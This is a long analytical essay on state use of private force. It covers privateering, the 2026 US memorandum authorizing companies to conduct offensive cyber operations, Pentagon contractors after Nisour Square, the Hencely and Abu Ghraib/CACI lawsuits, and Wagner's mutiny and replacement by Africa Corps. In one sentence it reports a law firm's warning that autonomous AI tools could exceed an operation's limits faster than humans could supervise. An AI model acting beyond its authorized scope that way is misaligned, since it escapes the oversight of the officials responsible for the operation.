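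A second explanation, that technology had made privateers obsolete, is doubtful. Joseph Choate, the chief American speaker on the subject at The Hague, argued that warships had become too specialized to be made from merchant ships, as supporters of the 1856 declaration had argued before him. That was a good reason not to send a converted merchant ship against a battleship, but privateers had always avoided warships when they could. In 1890 Alfred Mahan, the leading American naval theorist, still wanted to arm every fast American merchant ship and send it after enemy trade. The delegates at The Hague also wrote rules for converted merchant ships, which suggests they thought such ships were still useful.

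The telegraph is an even weaker explanation for the ban. In 1856 it could not reach a ship at sea, though it could carry news of a privateer's arrival in a foreign port. That news should have made privateers easier to control and so given governments less reason to ban them.

The growth of public navies explains the American case better. By 1900 the US Navy was much larger and the American merchant fleet had shrunk, so Mahan and other officers argued that the country now stood to gain from capturing trade with its own warships. This explains why the United States did not return to privateering, but not why it stopped, since the navy was still small for decades after 1815. The simplest reason may be that privateers lacked targets. The United States did not fight another major maritime trading power until the First World War, and Ross found that American privateers were useful only against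 an enemy with many merchant ships.

Tabarrok argues instead that privateers fell into disuse after the federal government made it hard to monitor their performance. This helps explain why governments preferred navies for escorts and blockades. It does less to explain the 1856 ban on privateering, since a prize court could check a capture as well then as in 1812.

Governments did not object to profit from capture as such. The signatories in 1856 banned privateers but left their navies free to make the same captures. Marcy pointed out that naval crews also received prize money, so anyone who condemned privateers for greed ought to condemn navies too. The United States paid prize money to its own sailors until 1899.

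The ban is therefore best explained as a bargain between governments, in which Britain removed a threat to its shipping and neutral countries gained safer commerce. This fits Thomson's view that private force ended because of problems between states more than domestic demands. In 1819 and 1820, peace societies in New England and Ohio petitioned Congress to abolish privateering, but Congress did not. The signatories also didn't need to take over any ships, because a privateer without a commission could go back to carrying cargo.

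### The memorandum of August 2026

Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) on 12 August 2026. It directs the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body set up in 2025, to authorize "Participating Companies" to carry out two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company collects information by secretly entering a computer system without the owner's permission. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system or the data on it.

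The companies may act only against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. They may not act against a group that is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

An operation would go through these steps:

1. A company passes a vetting process and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.
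2. The company proposes an operation. It may use leads from other businesses or from government agencies with which it has commercial agreements, but it must disclose those agreements.
3. Officials check that the target qualifies and that the operation will not interfere with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies or other departments. If it affects Americans or raises a question of international law, the Justice Department reviews it, and a judge may have to authorize it.
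4. Two executive directors, one from each department, review the proposal and give the company written approval and instructions.
5. The company acts under government supervision. If it finds that it has gone beyond the approval, for example by entering a computer in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. They must also review each company at least once a year.

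Either department may require a company to post a bond or keep money in escrow. The amount must be at least $1 million, and the company loses it if it breaks its contract. Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque* that the memorandum doesn't define "non-compliance". A company could therefore find it hard to judge how much of its money was at risk until it saw the contract.

The programme's legal basis is also uncertain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has an exception for law enforcement. The administration interprets this exception as covering private companies working for the government, but Hardy notes that no court has tested that interpretation.

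Even if the reading is right, it may protect a company only from federal prosecution. Criminals often route their attacks through other people's computers, and if a company damaged one of those computers, the owner could sue. The law firm Crowell, in an analysis on Mondaq, finds no apparent protection against such suits in the memorandum. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, raise a similar doubt. A company might also break the anti-hacking laws of the country where the computer is, which the president cannot waive. Lawfare tells potential participants to consider this risk.

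The directors had sixty days, until 11 October 2026, to write the programme's operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still moving to fill the leadership posts and that payment and protection for the companies remained unresolved. The procedures were probably late, since the people in those posts were supposed to write them. It is unclear whether the government has since issued them or whether any company has joined.

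The Threat Disruption Center, which opened in November, is separate from this programme, though both belong to the National Coordination Center. Its main private partner is the firm TRM Labs. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) describes it as carrying out an executive order from March. Companies there pause payments, take down websites and ban accounts under their own terms of service. A bank that pauses a customer's payment is acting on its own systems, so it doesn't need permission to hack anyone.

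### A commission of 1812 and a contract of 2026

| | American privateer, 1812 | Participating company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | An act of Congress | A presidential memorandum, relying on law enforcement powers |
| **Opponent** | A country at war with the United States | Foreign criminal groups, in peacetime |
| **Permission** | One commission for many captures | Written approval for each operation |
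| **Choice of target** | The captain, within his instructions | The company proposes and officials decide |
| **Pay** | A share of captured property | Not stated |
| **Security** | $5,000 or $10,000, always required | At least $1 million, if a department requires it |
| **Main check** | A prize court, after the capture | Officials, before the operation |
| **Harm to outsiders** | The prize court could award damages | Outsiders would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit |

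In Thomson's classification, privateering and the arrangement under the memorandum both count as privately owned force under state command. But a privateer captain chose his own targets for months at a time, whereas under the memorandum officials decide on every operation. Hardy calls the new arrangement a contractor programme, which describes it better than "privateering" does.

The difference in pay is just as important. Privateers' owners funded their own voyages in the hope of a rich capture, but the memorandum offers companies no share of anything they recover. The government might pay them a fee, depending on their contracts and on whether Congress provides the money.

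Companies might also earn money from their commercial agreements. The memorandum allows these agreements so that businesses can pass on information about threats, and it does not mention fees. If a bank could pay a company to pursue a gang that was robbing its customers, the company would have a reason to propose operations for clients who could afford them, though officials would still have to approve each operation.

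The million-dollar bond would affect companies unevenly. A privateer's $5,000 bond was a fifth of the cost of fitting out a typical ship, so losing it would have hurt most owners. The memorandum calls for both large companies and small specialists, but the new bond could keep a small firm out, while forfeiting it would be a negligible loss for a large technology company.

There is also no equivalent of the prize court, where a neutral shipowner could ask for his ship back. The owner of a computer damaged by mistake in 2026 might not know who damaged it. Prior approval should prevent some mistakes that the prize court could only correct afterwards, but it does little for people harmed by the mistakes it misses.

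### The bills that would bring back letters of marque

Some members of Congress want something much closer to privateering. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, S. 5000, and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9697. Lee said participants would be "splitting the profits with the federal government". The bill relies on Congress's constitutional power over letters of marque, a power the memorandum does not mention.

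According to Hardy, Lee's bill was "going nowhere" when Trump signed the memorandum four weeks later. Two other letters-of-marque bills, H.R. 4988 and S. 3567, are pending. The August programme does not depend on any of these bills.

Sharing the profits would solve the problem of pay but raise the question of who owns the money. The Hopewell and its cargo were British, so only its captors and the government had a claim to them in the United States. A criminal gang's money often belongs to its victims, so a court would have to decide how much to return before anyone could divide the rest, and there might be little left for the company.

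### The case for the programme and the objections to it

The best argument for the programme is that the government lacks the people to do this work alone. Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, and Help Net Security reports that most victims never file a report. In Hardy's summary, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren calls the memorandum "unexpectedly measured" and argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities. Companies could take on some of the rest.

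Companies have already done related work. Google announced a "disruption unit" in August 2025. In January 2026, with a court's approval, it took down a network that hackers used to hide their location, according to Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*. This shows that companies have the skill and can do some of the work through the courts, without the new programme.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has changed how he describes the companies' role. Shortly after the administration published its cyber strategy in March, he said he was not talking about companies "engaged in a cyber offensive campaign" (Defense One, 2026). In September he defended the new programme, saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

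Critics worry first about attribution, or identifying who is behind an attack. Coker (2026) reported warnings in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* that a mistake could escalate into a wider conflict. The risk is greatest with criminal groups that have ties to a government. Hardy complains that the memorandum excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* notes that the memorandum's definition can include criminal groups that receive state support.

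Based on the text, the Center is right about groups that a government supports but does not wholly direct, but Hardy's complaint is fair when applied to a government's own hackers. In doubtful cases, the group is presumed to be a legitimate target.

Retaliation is a more immediate concern for the companies. Crowell's analysis on Mondaq gives the example of Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that the FBI disrupted. The hackers flooded their opponents' systems with traffic and stopped only when they learned that they were attacking the FBI. They might not have stopped for a private company. Crowell also warns that AI tools acting on their own could exceed an operation's limits faster than people could supervise them. Steptoe adds that retaliation could reach American companies not involved in the programme.

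Foreign governments may also copy the policy. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points out that China revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defence sixteen days after Trump signed the memorandum. The timing is weak evidence that China was responding to the memorandum, because a government would normally need more than sixteen days to prepare such a revision.

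If an operation went wrong, the United States would find it hard to blame the company. The Center for Maritime Strategy cites the Alabama, a Confederate raider built in Britain that attacked Northern merchant ships during the Civil War. The British government, rather than the shipbuilders, later paid for the damage, although it had not ordered the attacks. Under the memorandum, American officials would have approved the operation in writing, and the company would have acted on the government's behalf.

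## What did the United States change after Blackwater's killings in Baghdad?

In September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the State Department killed Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The United States kept hiring armed guards, and within two years the number working for the Pentagon in Iraq had grown by half. The Pentagon improved its records of contractors, but they still had large gaps. The rules on who could sue a contractor stayed unsettled until 2026, when two Supreme Court decisions made suing easier for some victims and much harder for others.

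### Why the government wanted contractors

Wulf (2007), in *Privatizing and internationalizing violence*, traces the demand for private military contractors to the end of the Cold War. Governments cut their armies, which left many trained soldiers looking for work, and then sent the smaller armies on more missions abroad. The armies had also bought equipment they could not maintain without help from private technicians. After 2001, the "war against terror" stretched the armies further.

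Contractors were also politically convenient, because sending them draws less public attention than sending soldiers. Wulf's example is Colombia, where the American government hired military companies for an anti-drug campaign after Congress had ruled out using the armed forces.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon used security contractors to guard bases and convoys, escort people, and train police and soldiers. They were a small part of a much larger workforce of translators, builders, drivers and mechanics. Peters (2021), in *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq*, gives quarterly figures for both countries:

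| Period | Country | US troops | All Pentagon contractors | Security contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2007 | Iraq | 165,607 | 154,825 | Not reported |
| October–December 2007 | Iraq | 161,783 | 163,591 | 9,952 |
| April–June 2009 | Iraq | 134,500 | 119,706 | 15,279 |
| July–September 2011 | Iraq | 44,755 | 52,637 | 9,554 |
| July–September 2007 | Afghanistan | 24,056 | 29,473 | Not reported |
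| April–June 2012 | Afghanistan | 85,600 | 113,736 | 28,686 |
| July–September 2020 | Afghanistan | Withheld | 22,562 | 4,164, of whom 1,813 were armed |

These figures cover only people on Pentagon contracts, so they leave out the State Department's guards, including Blackwater's. In mid-2016, for example, only 2,485 of the about 7,140 contractors supporting American government operations in Iraq worked for the Pentagon.

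The number of security contractors in Iraq fell at first, to 7,259 in early 2008. It then doubled by mid-2009, while the number of troops fell by 16 percent. The early fall may not have been a reaction to the killings, since the Pentagon had just begun to publish these counts and outside analysts doubted their accuracy.

US citizens made up about 5 percent of the security contractors in Iraq at the 2009 peak and less than 2 percent of those in Afghanistan at the 2012 peak. The rest were local people or came from other countries. People debating whether contractors replace American soldiers can therefore overlook that the United States was largely paying foreigners to do security work.

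### What happened when the government limited troops

As the United States withdrew from Afghanistan, troops left faster than contractors. There were 1.4 contractors for each soldier in late 2012 and 2.8 by the spring of 2017. During the withdrawal, the Obama administration limited how many troops could be in the country.

General John Nicholson, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told the Senate in February 2017 that the Pentagon had to "substitute contractors for soldiers" to stay within the troop limit. Peters finds it hard to tell whether the figures support him. The number of contractors also fell by more than three-quarters over those years, and a base needs cooks and mechanics even when most of its soldiers have gone. But Nicholson was describing his own command, and he had little reason to invent a practice that made his force look less capable.

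The House of Representatives responded with a provision to discourage such substitution and require the Pentagon to brief Congress on it. The Senate's bill had no similar provision. In the final negotiations, Congress dropped the House provision and asked only for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans to avoid the practice where possible.

The latest official count, for January to March 2025, is about 20,356 Pentagon contractors across the Middle East and Central Asia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In late 2020 there were 43,809. Nearly all of the decline was in Afghanistan, which had 22,562 contractors in late 2020 and which American forces left in 2021. In the rest of the region the number hardly changed, from about 21,200 to 20,400.

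### What the government now counts

According to Peters, the Pentagon began releasing contractor figures in the second half of 2007 and has published a quarterly census since 2008. Pentagon officials say they have made the data more reliable since 2009, partly through a shared database that tracks contractors in war zones. The first figures covered the same quarter as the Nisour Square shooting, so the government may have decided to publish them before the shooting.

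In 2011 a commission that Congress had set up to study wartime contracting still found an "unhealthy over-reliance" on contractors. It criticized the Pentagon, the State Department and the American aid agency. From fiscal year 2011 to fiscal year 2019, the Pentagon committed a further $187 billion, in 2021 prices, to contracts in and around Iraq and Afghanistan.

The public record has also become less complete in some ways. The Pentagon stopped reporting how many contractors it had in Iraq at the end of 2013 and did not publish exact figures again until June 2015. In late 2017 it stopped publishing the number of troops in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. The defense secretary, James Mattis, argued that an enemy could learn from the trends. Outsiders can therefore find out how many contractors the Pentagon has in the region but cannot compare that figure with the number of troops they support.

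The quarterly census covers only one regional command. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might want similar figures for Latin America, Africa and Europe, and mentions the recent American operation in Venezuela and strikes in Nigeria.

A separate annual inventory helps enforce the rule that only officials may perform "inherently governmental" functions. For certain kinds of service contract worth more than $3 million, the Pentagon must collect data on the labour it bought and check that no contractor was performing such functions. It can also use the review to identify jobs that civilian employees should do. In the 2024 fiscal year, the inventory covered the equivalent of about 400,620 full-time contractors.

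The inventory is a weak check on armed contractors. It covers logistics, equipment, electronics and "knowledge-based" services, but does not list guarding, and the review happens after the government has bought the work. In a 2017 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called the data "unprocessed, retrospective", and mostly available elsewhere. An advisory panel has since recommended that Congress change or repeal the requirement.

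### When an injured soldier can sue

Counting contractors does not help the people they harm, who usually have to sue to get compensation. For years, military contractors could argue that a lawsuit over events in a war zone would interfere with the government's conduct of the war.

The Supreme Court narrowed that defence on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A suicide bomber wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked at the base for Fluor, an American contractor. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, accusing it of failing to supervise the bomber as its contract required.

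People generally cannot sue the federal government over harm caused by its combat activities in wartime. Fluor argued that this immunity should also cover its work. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit agreed, because the military had authority over how contractors supervised local workers at the base.

The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. It had ruled in 1988 that federal law could protect a contractor from a suit over something the government had told it to do, but Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone...* (2026), federal combat immunity now blocks a state-law claim only when the contractor's conduct can be considered the government's own. The Court did not decide whether Fluor had been negligent, and sent the case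 back to the lower courts.

A contractor in a war zone can no longer rely on the military's overall command to protect it from liability, so it now has a stronger financial reason to supervise its staff, as the owners of a privateer did in 1812.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government, so state law should not apply to combat operations. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the military for the attack. The trial could then examine why the army let the bomber work on the base, with officers called away to testify and sensitive documents at issue.

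This is a serious concern, since a contractor's best defence is now to show that an officer made the decision, but it is less persuasive in Hencely's own case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) points out that the Fourth Circuit had itself concluded that a court could decide his claims without judging whether military decisions were reasonable.

The government may end up paying for some of the new liability. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defense contractors are likely to reconsider their prices. Congress could also restore the broader immunity, limit protection to contractors who were following specific orders, or remove the protection entirely.

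### The Abu Ghraib verdict

Three Iraqis had a much longer fight with another contractor, the Virginia company CACI. School principal Suhail Al Shimari, fruit vendor Asa'ad Zuba'e, and journalist Salah Al-Ejaili were prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison near Baghdad where guards tortured detainees in 2003 and 2004. The US government had hired CACI to provide interrogators there. An army investigation in 2004 found that CACI employees had taken part in the abuse and encouraged it, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*. CACI denies any wrongdoing.

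The three men sued in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims over violations of international law in American courts. The first trial did not begin until April 2024, and the jury could not agree. In November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in all. *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the men, calls this the only case brought by victims of American torture after 2001 to reach trial.

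On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. The torture had happened abroad, where American statutes often do not apply. The majority answered that the United States, not Iraq, had controlled the prison, as Just Security reports.

In June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, which did not involve military contractors. It held that judges could not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law, because that was a job for Congress. It did not rule out suits over the three offences that English law recognized in the eighteenth century: violating a promise of safe passage, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy.

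After CACI asked for a rehearing, the men's lawyers argued that its conduct corresponded to piracy. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that CACI, like pirates, had pursued profit, committed acts of cruelty, and acted without a government's authorization where no foreign government had jurisdiction. The Fourth Circuit had itself used the phrase "modern-day pirates" in March.

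On 28 August the same court reversed its decision and ordered the case dismissed. The main opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 2026) is short and relies almost entirely on *Cisco*. Judge Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, answered the piracy argument in a separate opinion. He wrote that piracy meant robbery on the high seas, and that if torture in a prison counted as piracy, so would any modern human rights violation.

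Quattlebaum has the better argument about the word "piracy." The comparison also fits awkwardly with Thomson's distinction, in which a pirate acts on private authority, because CACI was in the prison under a government contract. The men's lawyers reasonably replied that no contract could authorize torture. But their argument required the court to treat piracy as a general term for lawless private violence, and the Supreme Court had just told judges to stop extending the 1789 law.

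The ruling also ended CACI's claim against the United States to recover whatever it had to pay the three men. If CACI had won that claim, American taxpayers would have covered the judgment and the company would have lost no more than its legal costs.

On 30 November 2026, the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) argues that *Cisco* still allows some suits and that theirs is one of them. The men have no other claims left in this case, because earlier rulings had reduced it to the two the jury decided.

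*Hencely* might help other foreign victims, since its rule does not seem to depend on the injured person's nationality. They would have to bring ordinary state-law claims, such as negligence or assault, and could still face filing deadlines and disputes over which country's law applies.

### Extra capacity and weaker control

Supporters of contracting say it frees soldiers for work that only soldiers should do and lets the military find linguists or mechanics quickly, without keeping them on the payroll for decades. The figures from Afghanistan support the claim about speed. The number of security contractors there rose from 3,689 in late 2008 to 28,686 in the spring of 2012, then fell to 2,472 by the autumn of 2014. Britain, by contrast, had to find places for the East India Company's European soldiers in 1858, and faced protests over the terms.

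The claim that contractors save money is less certain. Wulf argues that outsourcing works only when companies compete, the government knows what it wants, and someone checks the results. He found that the Pentagon often signed vague, open-ended contracts with a few large firms and had hired some military companies to oversee others. His 2007 account predates the later improvements in record-keeping, but the 2011 commission's criticism suggests the problems did not end quickly.

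Contractors may also be least dependable when the fighting is worst. In the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea in the late 1990s, both governments hired foreign aircraft and pilots. According to Wulf, Ethiopia's hired jets hardly flew because the companies on both sides did not want to lose their planes or crews. Privateers avoided warships for much the same reason. Most American contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan had support jobs, so the Ethiopian example applies mainly to companies that governments hire to fight.

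Wulf mainly objects that companies answer to their shareholders and clients rather than to a parliament, as a government does. He thinks some governments hire companies to avoid parliamentary control. Colombia is a good example, and Nicholson's testimony shows how a limit on troops can become less effective if the military can hire contractors instead.

Congress knew that contractors were replacing soldiers in Afghanistan, because a general had described it in a public hearing, but it settled for a briefing. It could have limited the number of contractors as well as soldiers. It could also give foreign victims a clear right to sue American contractors for torture, since the Supreme Court objected in *Cisco* to judges creating such rights, not to Congress doing so.

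## How did Russia use Wagner, lose control of it and absorb it?

Russia paid Wagner's fighters, lent them army weapons and for years denied any connection with them. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered them to sign contracts with the state by 1 July. A week before the deadline, Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized an army headquarters and sent a column towards Moscow. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the ministry took over most of Wagner's work in Africa. By August 2026 the ministry had not fully replaced Wagner in the Central African Republic, where the group has its own income from gold.

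### Prigozhin's companies and the state's money

Wagner first appeared in 2014, fighting alongside Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Its field commander, Dmitry Utkin, was a former officer of Russian military intelligence. Prigozhin had made his money in restaurants and catering, and his holding company, Concord, supplied the army with food. Until September 2022 he denied having anything to do with Wagner and sued journalists who said he did.

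Other firms connected with Prigozhin made money in the countries where Wagner fought. The Syrian government promised one of them, Evro Polis, a quarter of the output from any oil and gas fields it recaptured. In the Central African Republic, Wagner and its sister firms mined and exported diamonds and gold and sold hardwood, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Hoped Africa Corps Would Replicate Wagner's Success. It's Not Going Well*. The group eventually worked in nearly a dozen countries in Africa and the Middle East.

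These deals suited governments that had minerals but little cash. Like the East India Company in Bengal, Wagner could draw income from the territory it protected, although it had no legal power to tax or govern.

The Russian state funded Wagner's operations in Ukraine. From the summer of 2022, Prigozhin toured prisons and offered convicts a pardon in return for six months at the front. The American government estimated in early 2023 that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. Prigozhin could not have offered pardons on his own authority, because the state ran the prisons and only the president could grant pardons. Wagner also used the army's heavy equipment and aircraft extensively (Euromaidan Press, *Putin acknowledges that Russian state fully funded Wagner Group*, 2023).

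### A private company or an arm of the state?

The Kremlin benefited from confusion over Wagner's status. In February 2018 several hundred fighters, many of them from Wagner, attacked a position in eastern Syria that held American troops. Russian commanders told the Americans that the attackers were not theirs, and American aircraft killed many of the fighters. Because Russia had disowned the men, neither government had to treat the battle as a clash between the two countries.

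President Vladimir Putin abandoned the denials on 27 June 2023, three days after the mutiny. He told a group of soldiers that the state had "fully funded" Wagner, and gave figures for the year from May 2022 to May 2023. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports the payments to Wagner, and The Moscow Times (2023) the catering income:

| Payment | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
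| Wagner fighters' pay | 70.4 |
| Wagner fighters' bonuses | 15.9 |
| Insurance for Wagner | 110.2 |
| Concord's income from feeding the army | 80 |

Wagner received about 196 billion roubles, or $2.2 billion, in pay, bonuses and insurance. The $1 billion reported in many headlines covers only pay and bonuses. Insurance made up more than half of the total, probably because so many of the men were being killed or wounded.

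Putin had a motive for saying this, because he wanted the soldiers to believe that the state had paid Wagner's men and that Prigozhin had grown rich at its expense. He added that he hoped nobody had stolen anything, "or stole a small amount", and promised to look into it, according to The Insider's *Wagner PMC received $1bn in funding from the Russian government, Putin confirms*. His figures also cover only a single year, when Wagner was fighting mainly in Ukraine. They are good evidence that the state financed that campaign, but little evidence of who paid for operations in Africa, where Wagner had mines.

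The Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023) also examines what the admission means for Russia's legal responsibility. Funding alone would not make Russia responsible for everything Wagner did. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. A claim against Russia would similarly need evidence about who gave Wagner its orders.

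In July Putin told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner did not exist, since Russia had no law on private military organizations. By his own account, the state had spent billions of roubles on a body with no legal status.

"Private company" therefore describes Wagner's finances in Ukraine poorly, but its command fairly well. The men had signed up with Prigozhin's organization and took orders from his commanders. Thomson struggled to find any force that the state owned but private people directed. Wagner came close to being one on 24 June 2023, when Prigozhin sent state-paid men in army-supplied vehicles against the army's leaders.

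### From Bakhmut to the deadline of 1 July

In early 2023 Wagner was leading Russia's assault on Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine. In February Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. He also announced that Wagner had stopped recruiting in prisons, where the ministry now recruited for its own units. On 5 May he released a video in which he stood among the bodies of his fighters and shouted at Shoigu and Gerasimov by name. Wagner claimed to have captured the city on 20 May and began handing its positions to the army.

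On 10 June the ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the next day, and on 13 June Putin publicly backed the ministry. The state already paid Wagner's fighters, so the contracts mattered mainly because they would have put the fighters under the ministry's command. Prigozhin would have kept his catering business and some foreign interests but lost the force that made him important.

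On the evening of 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the ministry had attacked Wagner's camps and said he was going to deal with the ministry's leaders. The ministry denied the attack. The FSB, Russia's security service, opened a case against him for armed mutiny, which carries up to twenty years in prison, according to OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel Prigozhin*.

By the next morning Wagner had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a command centre for the war in Ukraine. Another column drove north and shot down several aircraft on the way, killing their crews. Putin went on television to call the revolt treason. That evening President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announced a settlement, and Prigozhin turned the column back about 200 kilometres from Moscow.

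Under the settlement, the FSB would drop the charges against Prigozhin and his men, and Prigozhin would move to Belarus. Janes (2023) noted in early July that it was uncertain whether he could keep his businesses. Putin told the fighters that they could sign contracts with the ministry, go home or go to Belarus. The terms were generous for people who had just killed Russian airmen, presumably because the government wanted them to disarm without a battle.

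Putin tried again to absorb Wagner peacefully. On 29 June he met Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin. He later told Kommersant that he had offered to let the men go on serving together under one of their own officers. Many of them nodded, he said, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and could not see them, said they did not agree. In July the defence ministry announced it had received more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's equipment, including tanks, and 2,500 tonnes of ammunition.

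On 23 August a private jet carrying Prigozhin and Utkin crashed north-west of Moscow, killing everyone on board. RFE/RL reports that Western intelligence believes it was an assassination. The Kremlin denied involvement.

### Why the attempt at absorption came first

In a recorded message on 26 June, Prigozhin said that Wagner was due to cease to exist on 1 July, that hardly any of its men had agreed to sign contracts with the Defence Ministry, and that he had marched to prevent its destruction. This account served his interests, because he wanted to avoid looking as if he had tried to overthrow Putin. But the timing supports it. He had insulted the ministry's leaders for months without marching, and he marched a week before the deadline.

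The quarrel still mattered. Prigozhin might have negotiated if he had trusted the minister, and the alleged attack on his camps may have helped him persuade his men to follow him. But he had been complaining about ammunition since February, so personal hatred does not explain why he acted in late June.

The ministry had also made the transfer dangerous by announcing when Prigozhin would lose his force, then leaving him in command of it, with its weapons, for three more weeks. It offered him little in return. By contrast, when Britain took over the East India Company's army in 1858, the Company's shareholders kept their dividend, and the Company had no independent commander who could lead its troops against London.

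### Africa Corps in Mali

The ministry created Africa Corps to take over Wagner's work in Africa. Some former Wagner commanders joined the ministry, and others joined state-backed units such as the Chechen force Akhmat, according to Digi24's *Putin vrea să retragă mercenarii Wagner din Republica Centrafricană*.

Sources disagree about when Africa Corps replaced Wagner in Mali, whose military government had brought in Wagner in 2021. Mint's *Russia Bet Backfires for Mali as Rebels Retake Key Desert Town* gives 2023, allAfrica's *Vers un enlisement de l'Africa Corps ?* (2026) gives June 2024, and Tharp's *"Mission Accomplished" Undone* (2026) gives mid-2025. Mid-2025 is the best date for the handover on the ground, because Wagner announced on 6 June 2025 that it had finished its mission and was leaving. The earlier dates probably reflect the creation of Africa Corps and a long period in which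 both names were in use.

Wagner's greatest success in Mali was the capture in November 2023 of Kidal, a northern town that Tuareg separatists had held for about a decade. On 25 April 2026 the separatists and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, launched attacks across the country and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, who had arranged the partnership with Russia. Africa Corps, facing encirclement in Kidal, negotiated a safe way out, as Princewill (2026) describes in *Rebels jeered Putin's troops out of a key African town*. It left weapons and drone equipment behind. Within ten days it had also abandoned Tessalit and started to leave Aguelhok, according to Antena 3's *Mercenarii trimişi de Putin să lupte în Mali au fost alungaţi*.

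Mali's army retook Kidal in early October with Russian support. The separatists said they had withdrawn without a direct fight because of Africa Corps' air power, according to allAfrica's *Mali Army Retakes Kidal With Russian Support* (2026). JNIM claimed an ambush on an Africa Corps convoy elsewhere on 28 September.

The record does not establish that the ministry's Africa Corps fought worse than Wagner. Wagner also suffered a disaster, in July 2024, when rebels killed at least 84 of its men in an ambush, according to Antena 3. Africa Corps faced a stronger enemy, an alliance between jihadists and separatists. A fair comparison would need to allow for that and for the number of men and aircraft each force had.

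Africa Corps also escorts fuel tankers to the capital, Bamako, which JNIM has tried to cut off. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) relays a report that Mali pays for this with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. The claim reached allAfrica through two other publications, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the Russian state has taken over both Wagner's work and the way Wagner was paid.

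### The Central African Republic

Moscow asked the Central African Republic to pay cash for Africa Corps. Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of a Le Monde report puts the price at $4 million to $15 million a month. The Central African government said it could not afford this. According to Digi24, it offered gold, uranium and iron ore instead, and said it would rather keep Wagner.

The price is between $48 million and $180 million a year. i24NEWS's *Remaining Wagner Group mercenaries build opioid-fueled criminal empire in Central African Republic* puts Wagner's income from illicit gold exports at $180 million a year, so Wagner may cost the country as much as Africa Corps would. But the government doesn't have to pay that money from its budget, and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra has relied on Wagner for his personal security for years.

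According to a June 2026 report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, as summarized by i24NEWS, people linked to Wagner are embedded in the Central African Republic's ministries, security services and customs. Wagner-linked interests also control Ndassima, the country's largest gold mine. i24NEWS reports that up to 500 fighters remain in one river region, while Le Monde puts the number nationwide at about 1,500.

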